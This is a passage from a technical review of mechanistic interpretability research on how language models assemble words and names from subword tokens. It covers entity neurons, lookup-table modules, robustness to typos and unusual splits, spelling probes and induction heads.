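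The ablations by Busigin and Pinter are more informative than the scaling curve. Removing the second layer's MLP output lowers average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any single MLP layer. That is still far above 0.43, the typical similarity between a word's representation and the result of running the model on a different word, so the layer doesn't supply the whole word by itself. Removing the first layer's MLP output causes a similar drop, though that may disrupt much more than word assembly.

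Removing any one MLP layer after layer 3 leaves canonicity above 0.93. This seems to conflict with the capitals experiment, since Kaplan and colleagues report that the MLP layers only begin to supply whole words around layers 3 and 4. But Kaplan and colleagues chose different layers for each word, while Busigin and Pinter removed the same layer for all words. If a layer were crucial for only 5% of words, and removing it lowered their canonicity by 0.35, the average would fall by less than 0.02. Reporting the largest drop for each word, and the layer where it occurs, would show whether averaging explains the apparent conflict.

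### How one model finds an athlete's sport

The Google DeepMind team examined the MLP layers in more detail. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability, so the set probably contains a few lucky guesses.

The researchers first removed everything the task didn't need. From layer 2 on, they replaced the output of every attention head with its average, which hardly affected the result. They also found that a linear probe, built from the weights of a later attention head, could read the sport from the last token of the name. With these changes, MLP layers 2 to 6 were enough to get the sport right about 85% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

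For two-token names, the researchers could also simplify the first two layers. The input to the remaining five MLP layers was then the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and accuracy was still 86%. These five layers therefore do what no linear function can, and the researchers extracted them from a trained model instead of building them for the purpose. The order of steps also agrees with the later patching results in other Pythia models.

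In the simplest explanation, which the team called single-step detokenization, many neurons would each act as an AND gate on the raw name tokens and write everything the model has stored about the athlete. Superposition would spread each athlete over several such neurons. All three predictions of this explanation failed.

If every neuron reads the raw tokens, the five layers should work in parallel, without using one another's results. To test this, the researchers replaced only the signals between MLP layers with their averages. Performance fell significantly, especially when they replaced the signals from layer 2. By itself, this is fairly weak evidence against parallel processing, because layer 2 might make some fixed change to the token vectors, such as doubling them, that later layers have adapted to during training.

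Neurons that recognise a person's name should matter for recalling every fact about that person. The researchers disabled one neuron at a time and compared the effects on nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact barely predicted its importance for another. The one exception was a moderate correlation between neurons' importance for the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and for the year of an Olympic appearance (1992), perhaps because both answers are years.

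The last prediction is that the neurons that pass the sport on to later layers perform the AND themselves. To test it, the researchers defined a measure they call non-linear excess. With $y$ for a neuron's average activation, it is

$$y(\text{Michael Jordan}) - y(\text{Michael, other surname}) - y(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + y(\text{neither})$$

An AND gate gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. A neuron that only adds up evidence from the two names gives 0, and one that responds to either name gives $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. If a neuron is itself the AND gate, the excess should arise in its nonlinear step and not already be present in its input. The median share that arose there was only about 23%, so earlier layers had evidently done most of the combining.

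The researchers warn that this last experiment involved many subjective choices, and that disabling single neurons can mislead if other neurons compensate. But each of the three tests could fail for a different reason, so their agreement is fairly convincing. At least in this model, getting from a name to a sport takes several layers.

### Scrambling first, then looking up

The team's second idea, "hash and lookup", explains why a model might need more than one step. A hash function turns similar inputs into codes that look unrelated. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith share a first name, but that is no evidence that they play the same sport. Early MLP layers might therefore scramble each full name into a vector with little resemblance to any other. Later layers could then store facts about these vectors without the Jordan and Duncan problem, because the sum of the vectors for Michael Jordan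 and Tim Duncan would no longer equal the sum for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan.

The early layers break up the sums. If an MLP layer were linear, the equation for the four names would hold exactly for its output. In most of the five layers, the output had lost about 60–70% of this additive structure. In the residual stream, which also keeps the original token vectors, the loss rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

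Other results count against pure scrambling, which should treat famous and unknown names alike. Even in layer 1, MLP outputs were larger for known names than for unknown combinations of the same name tokens. A probe could also extract some information about the sport from the earliest of the five layers, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly in later layers, apart from a larger step between layers 4 and 5.

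Part of that step comes from one neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.89. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies information about baseball that earlier layers have already computed. But when the researchers removed the directions most closely tied to this information, the AUROC fell only to 0.83, so the neuron seems to add some information itself.

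The baseball neuron responds to many names and stands for one property they share, so it is not an entry for a single name. Other neurons would have to supply the rest of what the model can recall about each player. The neuron also responded to text unrelated to baseball, such as "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia.

The team concluded that the strong form of hash and lookup is false, and that a weaker form, in which the early layers scramble names but also contain some knowledge, fits the evidence but is very hard to disprove. They say they "mostly failed at the ambitious version" of their goal, which was to explain how the five layers work. That seems right, and more effort may not have been enough. If the connection between a name and a sport is arbitrary, there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find.

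Their experiments also measure when the sport becomes readable, which may be after the model has identified the athlete. The five layers could be both assembling the name and retrieving the athlete's sport, and a test that uses only the sport can't separate the two.

### Names with a neuron of their own

Later work on other models found something closer to a dictionary. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or work. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

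For each of 200 popular entities, they gave the model Qwen2.5-7B prompts that mention the same name in different connections, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name and standardised its activation $z$ against a set of unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

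which is high for a neuron that responds both strongly and consistently. The top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

The score probably favours early layers. In later layers, the last token of a name contains more information from the surrounding text, so neurons' activations there vary more between "the origin of" and "the location of", which lowers their score. A neuron in layer 15 that reliably recognises Donald Trump could score lower than one in layer 1 that receives little information from the rest of the prompt. Yona and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make the choice of neuron unstable.

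The interventions are stronger evidence because they test what the chosen neurons do. In the first, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by factors from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed this test.

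Yona and colleagues interpret this as showing that the neurons are necessary for recall. But a factor of −3 reverses a neuron's contribution and triples its size, which could suppress facts about Obama even if recall normally depends mostly on other neurons. A factor of 0 is the proper test of necessity because it removes the contribution without adding an opposite one.

In the second intervention, the researchers tried to produce the knowledge without the name. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the hidden state at X to an average over many entities, and then activated a single neuron belonging to the entity in question. On 109 questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With the average state alone, or with a neuron belonging to a different entity, the figure was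 1.8%.

This is a striking effect for one neuron, but the 63.3% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, with factors up to 200, and scored only the first token of each answer. The result shows that the neuron's output vector can stand in for the name, but not that the neuron acts alone when the model reads the name in ordinary text.

### Do entity cells recognise whole names?

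Many of the 200 entities, such as Paris and Japan, have short names that may need no assembly. For longer names, an entity cell might respond to the combination of tokens or just to the last word. The published list of neurons contains evidence for both. "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, as do "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". A neuron that responds to both a city and a football club is probably responding to the word "Madrid". But "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons, in layers 1 and 4, even though they end in the same word.

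Different forms of the same name give clearer support. "FBI" and its full form lead to the same top neuron, and versions of "Paris" in several languages and scripts also share a top neuron. Since these forms can share few or no tokens, the neuron can't be matching just one token. It would have to respond to several separate patterns, or receive inputs that earlier steps have already made similar.

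The results are much weaker outside the Qwen family. The table shows how many of the 200 neurons passed the first intervention, and how many of those also passed a version of the second. To pass, a neuron had to raise the answer's probability to at least 30% of its value with the real name, and clearly above both controls.

| Model | Passed the first test | Also passed the second |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
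| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in OLMo, which has the best results of the other four models, suppressing a neuron also affected the control entity. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B has the same top neuron as the original for 190 of the 200 entities, but it is a further-trained copy of the original, so this isn't independent confirmation. Qwen3-8B gave mixed results.

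Differences in popularity may reconcile the entity-cell findings with the athlete study. Yona and colleagues chose very popular entities and found that their method works better for more popular ones. A name that appears very often in the training text may have its own neuron, while a minor baseball player's name shares neurons with other names. The difference between model families remains unexplained.

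### A signal that a name is known

If MLP layers work like a dictionary, they should also behave differently when there is no entry. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found a signal of this kind in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B using sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rewrite a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a very large set, and those directions can pick out features that superposition spreads across many neurons.

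The researchers collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They looked for directions that are active at the last token of the name for one group but not the other.

Some directions for known entities and some for unknown entities work across all four types of entity. The direction for known entities is active for the song "Yellow Submarine", and the one for unknown entities is active for the invented "Turquoise Submarine". Both titles end in the same word, so the directions must depend on how the words combine. The direction for unknown entities was also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

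This signal affects whether the model answers a question. Strengthening the direction for unknown entities made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown entities, and could even make it refuse a question about LeBron James. Strengthening the direction for known entities could make it invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

In Gemma 2 2B, the directions separate known from unknown names best from about layer 9 on. For two-token words in the same model, Busigin and Pinter found that most of the information needed to identify the word is in place by layer 2. The two experiments use different material, but the order is what one would expect if a model first combines a name's tokens and then detects whether it has stored anything about the name. Like the "known word" signal that the word/nonword probe might have detected, the directions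 don't show which name the model recognised.

### Giving a model a real lookup table

If much of the computation in early layers imitates a lookup table, a model with a real lookup table should need less computation there. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), at DeepSeek and Peking University, tested this in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. To show how many layers the imitation can take, they cite the *Patchscopes* readings for "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last token, the first three layers yield only descriptions of Wales as a country. Layers 4 and 5 yield a royal title, and layer 6 is the first to identify Diana.

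Their module, called Engram, takes the last two and the last three tokens at each position. Hash functions convert each sequence into row numbers in a set of large tables, and the module retrieves the vectors stored in those rows. The same tokens always lead to the same rows, so this part really is a lookup. A gate then compares the retrieved vector $e$ with the current hidden state $h$. Leaving out some rescaling, its value is

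$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot W e}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix, $d$ is the length of the hidden state and $\sigma$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The module multiplies a transformed version of $e$ by $\alpha$ and adds it to the residual stream, after some light processing. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, the gate stays nearly closed.

The researchers trained two models of about 27 billion parameters each on the same data, with the same amount of computation per token. One used 5.7 billion of its parameters for the tables. That model did better on tests of knowledge, and its gains on tests of reasoning were often larger. For example, it scored 55.9% on BBH, a collection of hard tasks, compared with 50.9% for the other model. In the researchers' examples, the gate opens at the end of names and fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and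 "By the way".

Cheng's group also compared the two models' hidden states at the last tokens of names. The states after layer 5 of the model with tables were most similar in structure to those after about layer 12 of the ordinary model. The group concludes that the tables relieve the early layers of reconstructing fixed knowledge and so make the network effectively deeper. This supports the idea that early layers normally do work that a lookup could replace. The evidence about ordinary models is indirect, though, because it doesn't show how they do that work, and the comparison used names instead of split words.

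The best place for the tables also fits the earlier findings. Cheng and colleagues moved a single module from layer to layer in a smaller, 12-layer model. Prediction error was lowest at layer 2 and rose as the module moved deeper. Layer 1 was also worse than layer 2, which they attribute to the gate having no context to judge whether a stored entry fits, because the hidden state has not yet gone through attention.

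Switching off the tables in the trained 27-billion-parameter model left it with only 29–44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge but 81–93% on reading comprehension, so the tables had come to store many of its facts. With total size fixed, the model performed best when the tables held about 20–25% of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. Prediction error rose when they held more.

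Other developers have adopted the design. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) combines hashed token sequences with the same kind of gate. Removing the gate was among the changes that hurt Engram most. A table returns the same vector for "break a leg" in every context, so the model still has to compute whether that entry applies.

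## What happens with typos, unusual splits and single characters?

One wrong letter can change all of a word's tokens, so a lookup table that stores words under exact token sequences would be of little use for misspelled text. Llama 2 has a single token for "development", but in examples from Kaplan and colleagues, its tokenizer splits "develoment" into `de | vel | oment` and "develfopment" into `dev | elf | op | ment`. To recognise the word, the model has to map these pieces to "development", even though they don't spell it.

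### Words with a wrong letter

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their logit lens test on misspelled words. They took single-token words and swapped two letters, deleted one or inserted one. They counted a match with the embedding of the correct spelling as a recovery. Llama 2 7B recovered about 40% of the words at its best layer, around layer 15, and 66% in at least one layer. For correctly spelled words that were artificially split, the figures were over 80% and 93.2%.

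A typo roughly halves recovery at the best layer. The wrong letter may not be the only cause, because typos also produce different tokens than the correctly spelled splits do, and some token combinations are harder to assemble than others.

A failed match also doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the text. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word ("cygnet"). They kept only the definitions that the model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. Gemma 2 2B still gave the right answer 86% of the time, and the 27B version 95%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the definitions on which each model was most confident. The rest of the definition also helps,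 since "swan" still narrows down the answer when "young" becomes "youneg".

The researchers then looked for neurons that respond to typos. To separate the effect of a typo from that of an unusual split, they also split the correct word into the same number of tokens. "Youneg" becomes `you | neg`, for example, so they compared it with `y | oung` as well as with the intact word. With $s_n$ for the average activation of neuron $n$, they ranked neurons by

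$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

and called the top 0.5% "typo neurons". The table shows the accuracy of three Gemma 2 models with these neurons on and off.

| Model | Clean text | Clean text, neurons off | One typo | One typo, neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
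| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by at most three points, so the selected neurons matter. But they matter at least as much for clean text. Switching them off lowered the 2B model's accuracy by 16 points on clean definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that these neurons may also process general features of grammar and word form, which makes "typo neurons" a misleading name.

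In every model tested, many of these neurons are in the middle layers. In Gemma 2, more of these neurons were active at 20–40% of the model's depth when the model answered correctly despite the typo. The researchers suggest that these layers use the rest of the sentence to repair the word. If so, part of the repair happens after the layers that assemble correctly spelled words.

### Text fed one character at a time

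With single characters, all the letters are right, but the model receives almost none of the tokens it would normally see. Yang and colleagues measured how many of the usual tokens reappear inside the model. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of different tokens that the text would normally contain. At each layer $\ell$, the researchers applied the logit lens, this time with the output embeddings, to every character position. They collected the five best matches from each position in a set $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$. The word recovery score is the share of the usual tokens found in that set:

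$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

If a text normally has the two tokens "natural" and "gas", and only "gas" turns up, the score is 0.5.

The score is generous because a token counts wherever it appears. The output embeddings normally predict the next token, so a match in a late layer could be a guess about an upcoming word. To check this, the researchers also counted matches only at the token's own characters. The scores were slightly lower, but the differences between models and layers remained.

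They compared the scores with accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The ranges in the table cover all four.

| Model | Recovery at the best layer | Change in accuracy with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.7–96.8% | −3.5 to −7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.4–75.5% | −2.3 to −9.1 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7–73.6% | −30.8 to −35.8 points |

The results for Gemma and Llama fit the idea that recovering words makes a model robust, but Qwen's don't. On the easier ARC science questions, Qwen and Llama recover similar shares of the tokens (75.0% and 72.2%), but Qwen loses 2.3 points of accuracy and Llama loses 35.8.

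Llama 3.2 3B is less than half the size of Qwen2.5 7B, which could explain some of the gap but not all of it. *Broken Tokens?* tested the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of question and found a loss of 21.5 points, compared with 3.6 for Qwen2.5 7B. The timing of recovery doesn't explain the gap either, because Llama and Qwen both recover most tokens late, while Gemma recovers most of them in its early layers.

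The score may also miss some of the words Qwen recovers, because it counts a word only if the hidden state resembles that word's output embedding. A model could represent the word in another form that its later layers can use. Alternatively, Qwen may make better use of the words it recovers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar recovery can differ greatly in robustness, and none of the design features they examined explains why.

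### Removing the recovered words

Recovery could still be necessary within each model even if it doesn't explain the differences between them. To test this, Yang and colleagues deleted the recovered words from the hidden states. For a word $t$, they took its output embedding $w_t$ as a direction and subtracted the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (w_t \cdot h)\,w_t$$

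If $w_t$ has unit length, this removes exactly that part of the state. They did this only at the word's characters, from a chosen layer up to the last.

In Gemma and Qwen, as in Llama, deletions did great damage when they began in the early layers but little when they began later. Many of the words that raise Qwen's and Llama's scores in late layers therefore seem to contribute little to the answer, which is another reason the best-layer score is a poor guide to robustness.

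Starting earlier also means more deletions, so some of the damage could come from repeatedly altering the hidden states. Deleting an unrelated word's direction the same number of times would show how much of the damage this causes.

In the second test, the researchers blocked attention between characters of the same word by setting the scores for those pairs to minus infinity before the softmax. Their formula, as written, also prevents each character from attending to itself. Accuracy fell much further when the blocking began in early layers than when it began later, as one would expect if early layers use attention to combine the letters.

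In one example, the researchers spelled out "What is the capital of France?" in single characters and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, followed by Rome at 0.17, Berlin at 0.12 and Madrid at 0.07. Most of the model's top guesses were still capitals, so it had lost most of the information about which country the question named, but the blocking had not disrupted its processing in general.

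"Paris" still came first, but only narrowly. Characters after "France" could attend to each of its letters separately, so the model may have partly assembled the word there. This is a single prompt, but it shows the damage much more clearly than a drop in average accuracy, which could have many causes.

### How much re-splitting do models tolerate?

Splitting text into single characters is more extreme than most other unusual splits. *Broken Tokens?* compared random splits with single-character splits on 20 English benchmarks, using three instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to respond to requests.

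| Model | Performance kept, random splits | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Base models, which lack the extra training, behave very differently. Given a question in single characters, they produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Yet the base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated oddly split words 90.8% of the time, nearly as often as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). So the base model probably does recognise the words, despite its garbled answers. However, the repetition test is only moderate evidence that models assemble words, since a model might copy the pieces in order without forming the whole word.

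The researchers' explanation is that both versions mistake an unusual split for a misspelling. They showed the models a real misspelling next to a correct word with an unusual split and asked which was misspelled. The base version chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it imitates the supposed mistakes, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to write fluent answers whatever the question looks like.

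A training experiment with Llama 3.2 1B supports this. When researchers trained the model on requests and responses in a chat format, 78.6% of the words it wrote in reply to single-character input were common English words. The share was only 7% when they trained it on the same material without marking the boundary between request and response. The tolerance seen in benchmarks therefore depends on both how the model was trained to respond and its ability to assemble words.

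Llama 2 can completely fail to combine the pieces of even a correctly spelled word. When "advanced" is split as `_advance | d`, the model treats the `d` as the start of a new word. But for the split `_ad | vanced`, Busigin and Pinter measured a KL divergence of only 0.05 from the next-token probabilities after the intact word. "Advance" is already a complete word, and the tokenizer normally never leaves a lone `d` after it, because "advanced" has its own token. The model has therefore had little opportunity to learn that this `d` belongs to the word before it.

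Ghosh and Jyothi found that this tolerance is weaker outside English. One possible reason is that re-splitting usually produces more tokens, so they repeated one benchmark using only splits with 95–105% as many tokens as the normal version. Most of the loss remained, so the unfamiliar boundaries themselves must cause much of it.

They also tested the models' representations directly, by using the final hidden state of a sentence to find its translation among other sentences. Unusual splits made this harder for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The effect was largest in Thai and smaller in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This suggests that the splits affect how the models represent a sentence, not just how they phrase an answer.

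Larger models handle random splits a little better. On a multilingual question-answering test, random splits reduced the performance of Qwen3 4B by 14.6% and that of the 14B version by 10.8%.

Ghosh and Jyothi also propose a remedy: training the model further on many different splits of the same sentences. They trained Qwen3 8B on English science questions, with 30 versions of each. Averaged over all languages, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on normal text and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits. But training on 30 identical copies with normal tokens already raised these figures to 81.2% and 73.7%. The model became better at the questions but hardly any more tolerant of unusual splits, as the relative loss from random splits was 8.5% before the training and 8.6% after it.

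### Does assembling a word hide its spelling?

Language models learn a good deal about spelling, even though a model that receives "development" as one token is not given its letters. A model that assembles a word from pieces might also lose the spelling while keeping the meaning. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Long tokens contain more letters, so the researchers matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. The probes were still right 75.5% of the time for GPT-2 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-J, compared with 50% for guessing.

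To find where this knowledge comes from, they trained small models on altered text. A model trained on ordinary text reached 66.7% accuracy. When they replaced each token with a fixed random string, which keeps the grammar but breaks the link between spelling and meaning, accuracy fell to 53.8%. Spelling is informative because words with similar spellings often have related meanings or grammatical roles, like the many English adverbs that end in "ly".

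A model trained on text in which every letter was random still reached 58.2% accuracy. The only regularities left came from the tokenizer. If the rule for joining "b" and "c" has low priority, the tokenizer often leaves a boundary between them, so tokens ending in "b" tend to come before tokens starting with "c". The model can learn this pattern without seeing any letters. When the researchers used whole words as tokens, accuracy on the random text was exactly 50%.

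Language models are better at identifying which letters a token contains than where those letters are. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested how well models spell single tokens of at least five letters after seeing a few examples. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of the tokens correctly, while Amber 6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9% correctly. Probes on Llama's embeddings identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy but did worse with each later letter. In probes on the hidden states as the model wrote out the letters, accuracy for the later ones rose sharply near the middle of the network.

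So the model seems to reconstruct much of the spelling when it needs it, instead of reading it from the embedding. But the later probes also had an easier task. To predict the third letter of "token", for example, they used a state from after the model had received "t" and "o", which already narrow down the next letter.

The evidence on words of several tokens comes from letter counting. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were evenly divided among one, two and three, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. The base models did little better than guessing, and most of the instruction-tuned models reached only about 40%. Qwen2.5 3B nearly always answered "1".

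Yet linear probes could read the correct count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, so assembling the word had evidently not erased its spelling. This may be compatible with Feucht and colleagues' finding that a word's pieces become hard to read at the last token, because a model that has recognised a word could use what it has learned about that word's letters without keeping the original pieces.

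The 80% may be somewhat too high. Words with three "e"s tend to be longer than words with none, and the researchers, unlike Sato and Sasano, did not match their words for length. A probe can also add up traces of individual letters by itself, so its success doesn't show that the model has counted them, as Datta and colleagues conclude.

They blame the wrong answers mainly on the last layers. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final layer shifted about 30 percentage points of probability towards the model's habitual answer, "1". But they measured this only on questions the model got wrong. That choice favours cases where the last layers happened to push towards a wrong answer, so it probably exaggerates the effect. Some information is also lost earlier. In the same model, probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer, than at the end of the word.

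Giving a model the letters directly helps with tasks that depend on them. In *Broken Tokens?*, Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly 66.5% of the time with normal tokens and 73.5% with single characters. Its score for inventing phrases to fit an acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. The same change lowers its scores on general knowledge, so the best way to split a text depends on the task.

Letter information may also help with tasks other than spelling. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) found that adding this information to the token embeddings improved models of several sizes on standard benchmarks, most of which have no obvious connection to spelling.

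The counting results from Datta and colleagues apply to fairly small models that had to give the answer as their next token. They don't show how well the much larger models of late 2026 count letters, especially when they can work through the problem first. A model that writes a word out letter by letter gives itself separate tokens to count, and Llama 3 8B could already spell most single tokens this way.

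## What can an assembled word be used for?

Once a word or name is assembled at its last token, later layers can use the resulting vector to recall facts about the word, copy it elsewhere in the text or translate it. Engineers can also extract the vector and turn it into a new vocabulary entry. These uses are a stricter test of the vector than a readout, because the model has to use it in further computation.

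### Recalling facts about a name

Research on factual recall had found that the last token of a name was important before most of the work on split words. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts, such as one about which city the Space Needle is in. They added noise to the embeddings of the name, then restored one clean hidden state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 output at the name's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP layers accounted for most of this effect.

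Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, applied the logit lens to that state and counted how many of the 50 best-matching tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL, the matches for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share of such tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% for the average of the name's token embeddings. They called this process subject enrichment. In their account, information about the question ("is owned by") then reaches the end of the prompt, where attention heads extract the matching fact from the enriched state.

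Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL lowered the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention lowered it by less than 30%. But this experiment can't separate enrichment from assembly. GPT-2 XL is among the slower models to assemble words in Busigin and Pinter's comparison, so removing ten early MLP layers probably also leaves many names unassembled.

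The roles of attention and MLP layers in factual recall may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall in Qwen-based models depends mostly on early attention layers. This seems to conflict with the single neurons for famous names that Yona and colleagues found in the early MLP layers of Qwen2.5-7B. However, early attention also combines the tokens of a name, so disabling it could prevent the MLP layers from recognising the name. The paper does not establish why Qwen-based models differ, but one of its two hypotheses concerns how the tokenizer splits names.

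### Two ways to copy a word

Models often have to repeat something from earlier in a text. The usual explanation for how they do this is induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If a text contains "waxwing" as `w | ax | wing` and a second `w` appears later, an induction head attends to the earlier `ax` and makes it more likely as the next token. Copying tokens this way can't explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the two phrases have different numbers of tokens and none of the French tokens appears in the answer.

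In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose that language models have two routes for copying. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name. The idea comes from a theory of human reading, in which people can either sound out the letters or go straight to the meaning. One patient who could no longer sound out words after a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot".

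To find concept heads, the researchers built prompts with two halves. The first half is a string of random tokens followed by a name or word, such as `w | ax | wing`. The second half repeats the random tokens and then stops after `w`. In a corrupted version, they replaced the entire first half with other random tokens, which left the model nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the clean run, at the position just before the second `w`, and patched it into the corrupted run. The score is the average rise in the probability of the word's second token, $c_2$, over a set $C$ of 1,024 names:

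$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big(P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big)$$

In the example, $c_2$ is `ax`, the next-next token as seen from the patched position. A head that promotes only the next token would make `w` more likely, but `w` is already in the prompt. If `ax` becomes more likely, the head's output must have contained information about the rest of the word, which later layers carried forward one position. For token heads, the researchers used random tokens instead of names and measured the probability of the next token.

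The best concept head in Llama 2 7B scored about ten times as high as the runner-up, but it raised the probability of the second token by only about 0.1 percentage points. The score is therefore more useful for ranking heads than for judging how much each one matters.

A head might also score well by copying a list of upcoming tokens, whatever they are. To check this, the researchers measured the same effect on the second token of random sequences, and the largest effects were at least three times smaller. This suggests that the heads copy meaningful units, though some of the difference may again come from the model's ability to complete familiar names.

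The two kinds of head also attend to different places. Llama 2 splits "windowpane" into `window | p | ane`. When the model repeats a phrase that ends in "the windowpane" and reaches the second "the", the top token heads attend to `window`, the token they are about to copy, while the top concept heads attend to `ane`, where an assembled representation should be. Across all heads in the model, the concept score correlates with attention to the last token of a name (0.44), and the token score with attention to the next token (0.63). These figures use attention weighted by the size of the value vectors, which avoids one of the usual problems with attention weights.

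The two labels describe roles better than separate groups of heads. One of the top token heads in Llama 2 also attends to `ane`. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier occurrence of the current one. No single operation dominated in 1,005 of the heads.

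### Removing each kind of head

The strongest evidence for two routes comes from ablation. Feucht and colleagues gave models a list of ten words, followed by the start of a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads of one kind with their averages. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
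|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | much worse | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | fails |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |

Each ablation harms one kind of task and spares the other, whereas general damage to the model would have harmed both. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because either route can copy them.

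Without its top 32 token heads, Llama 2 also began to paraphrase. When asked to copy a sentence containing "reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", it left out "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to" to "comments on". Llama 3 8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it as a more compact list comprehension. These are selected examples, and the researchers removed 32 heads because this showed the effect without stopping the copying altogether.

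Llama 3 and OLMo 2 gave similar results on the word lists, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The pattern was weaker but still present when every word was a single token, so concept heads seem to copy word meanings whether or not the model had to assemble the word first.

### The same meaning in another language

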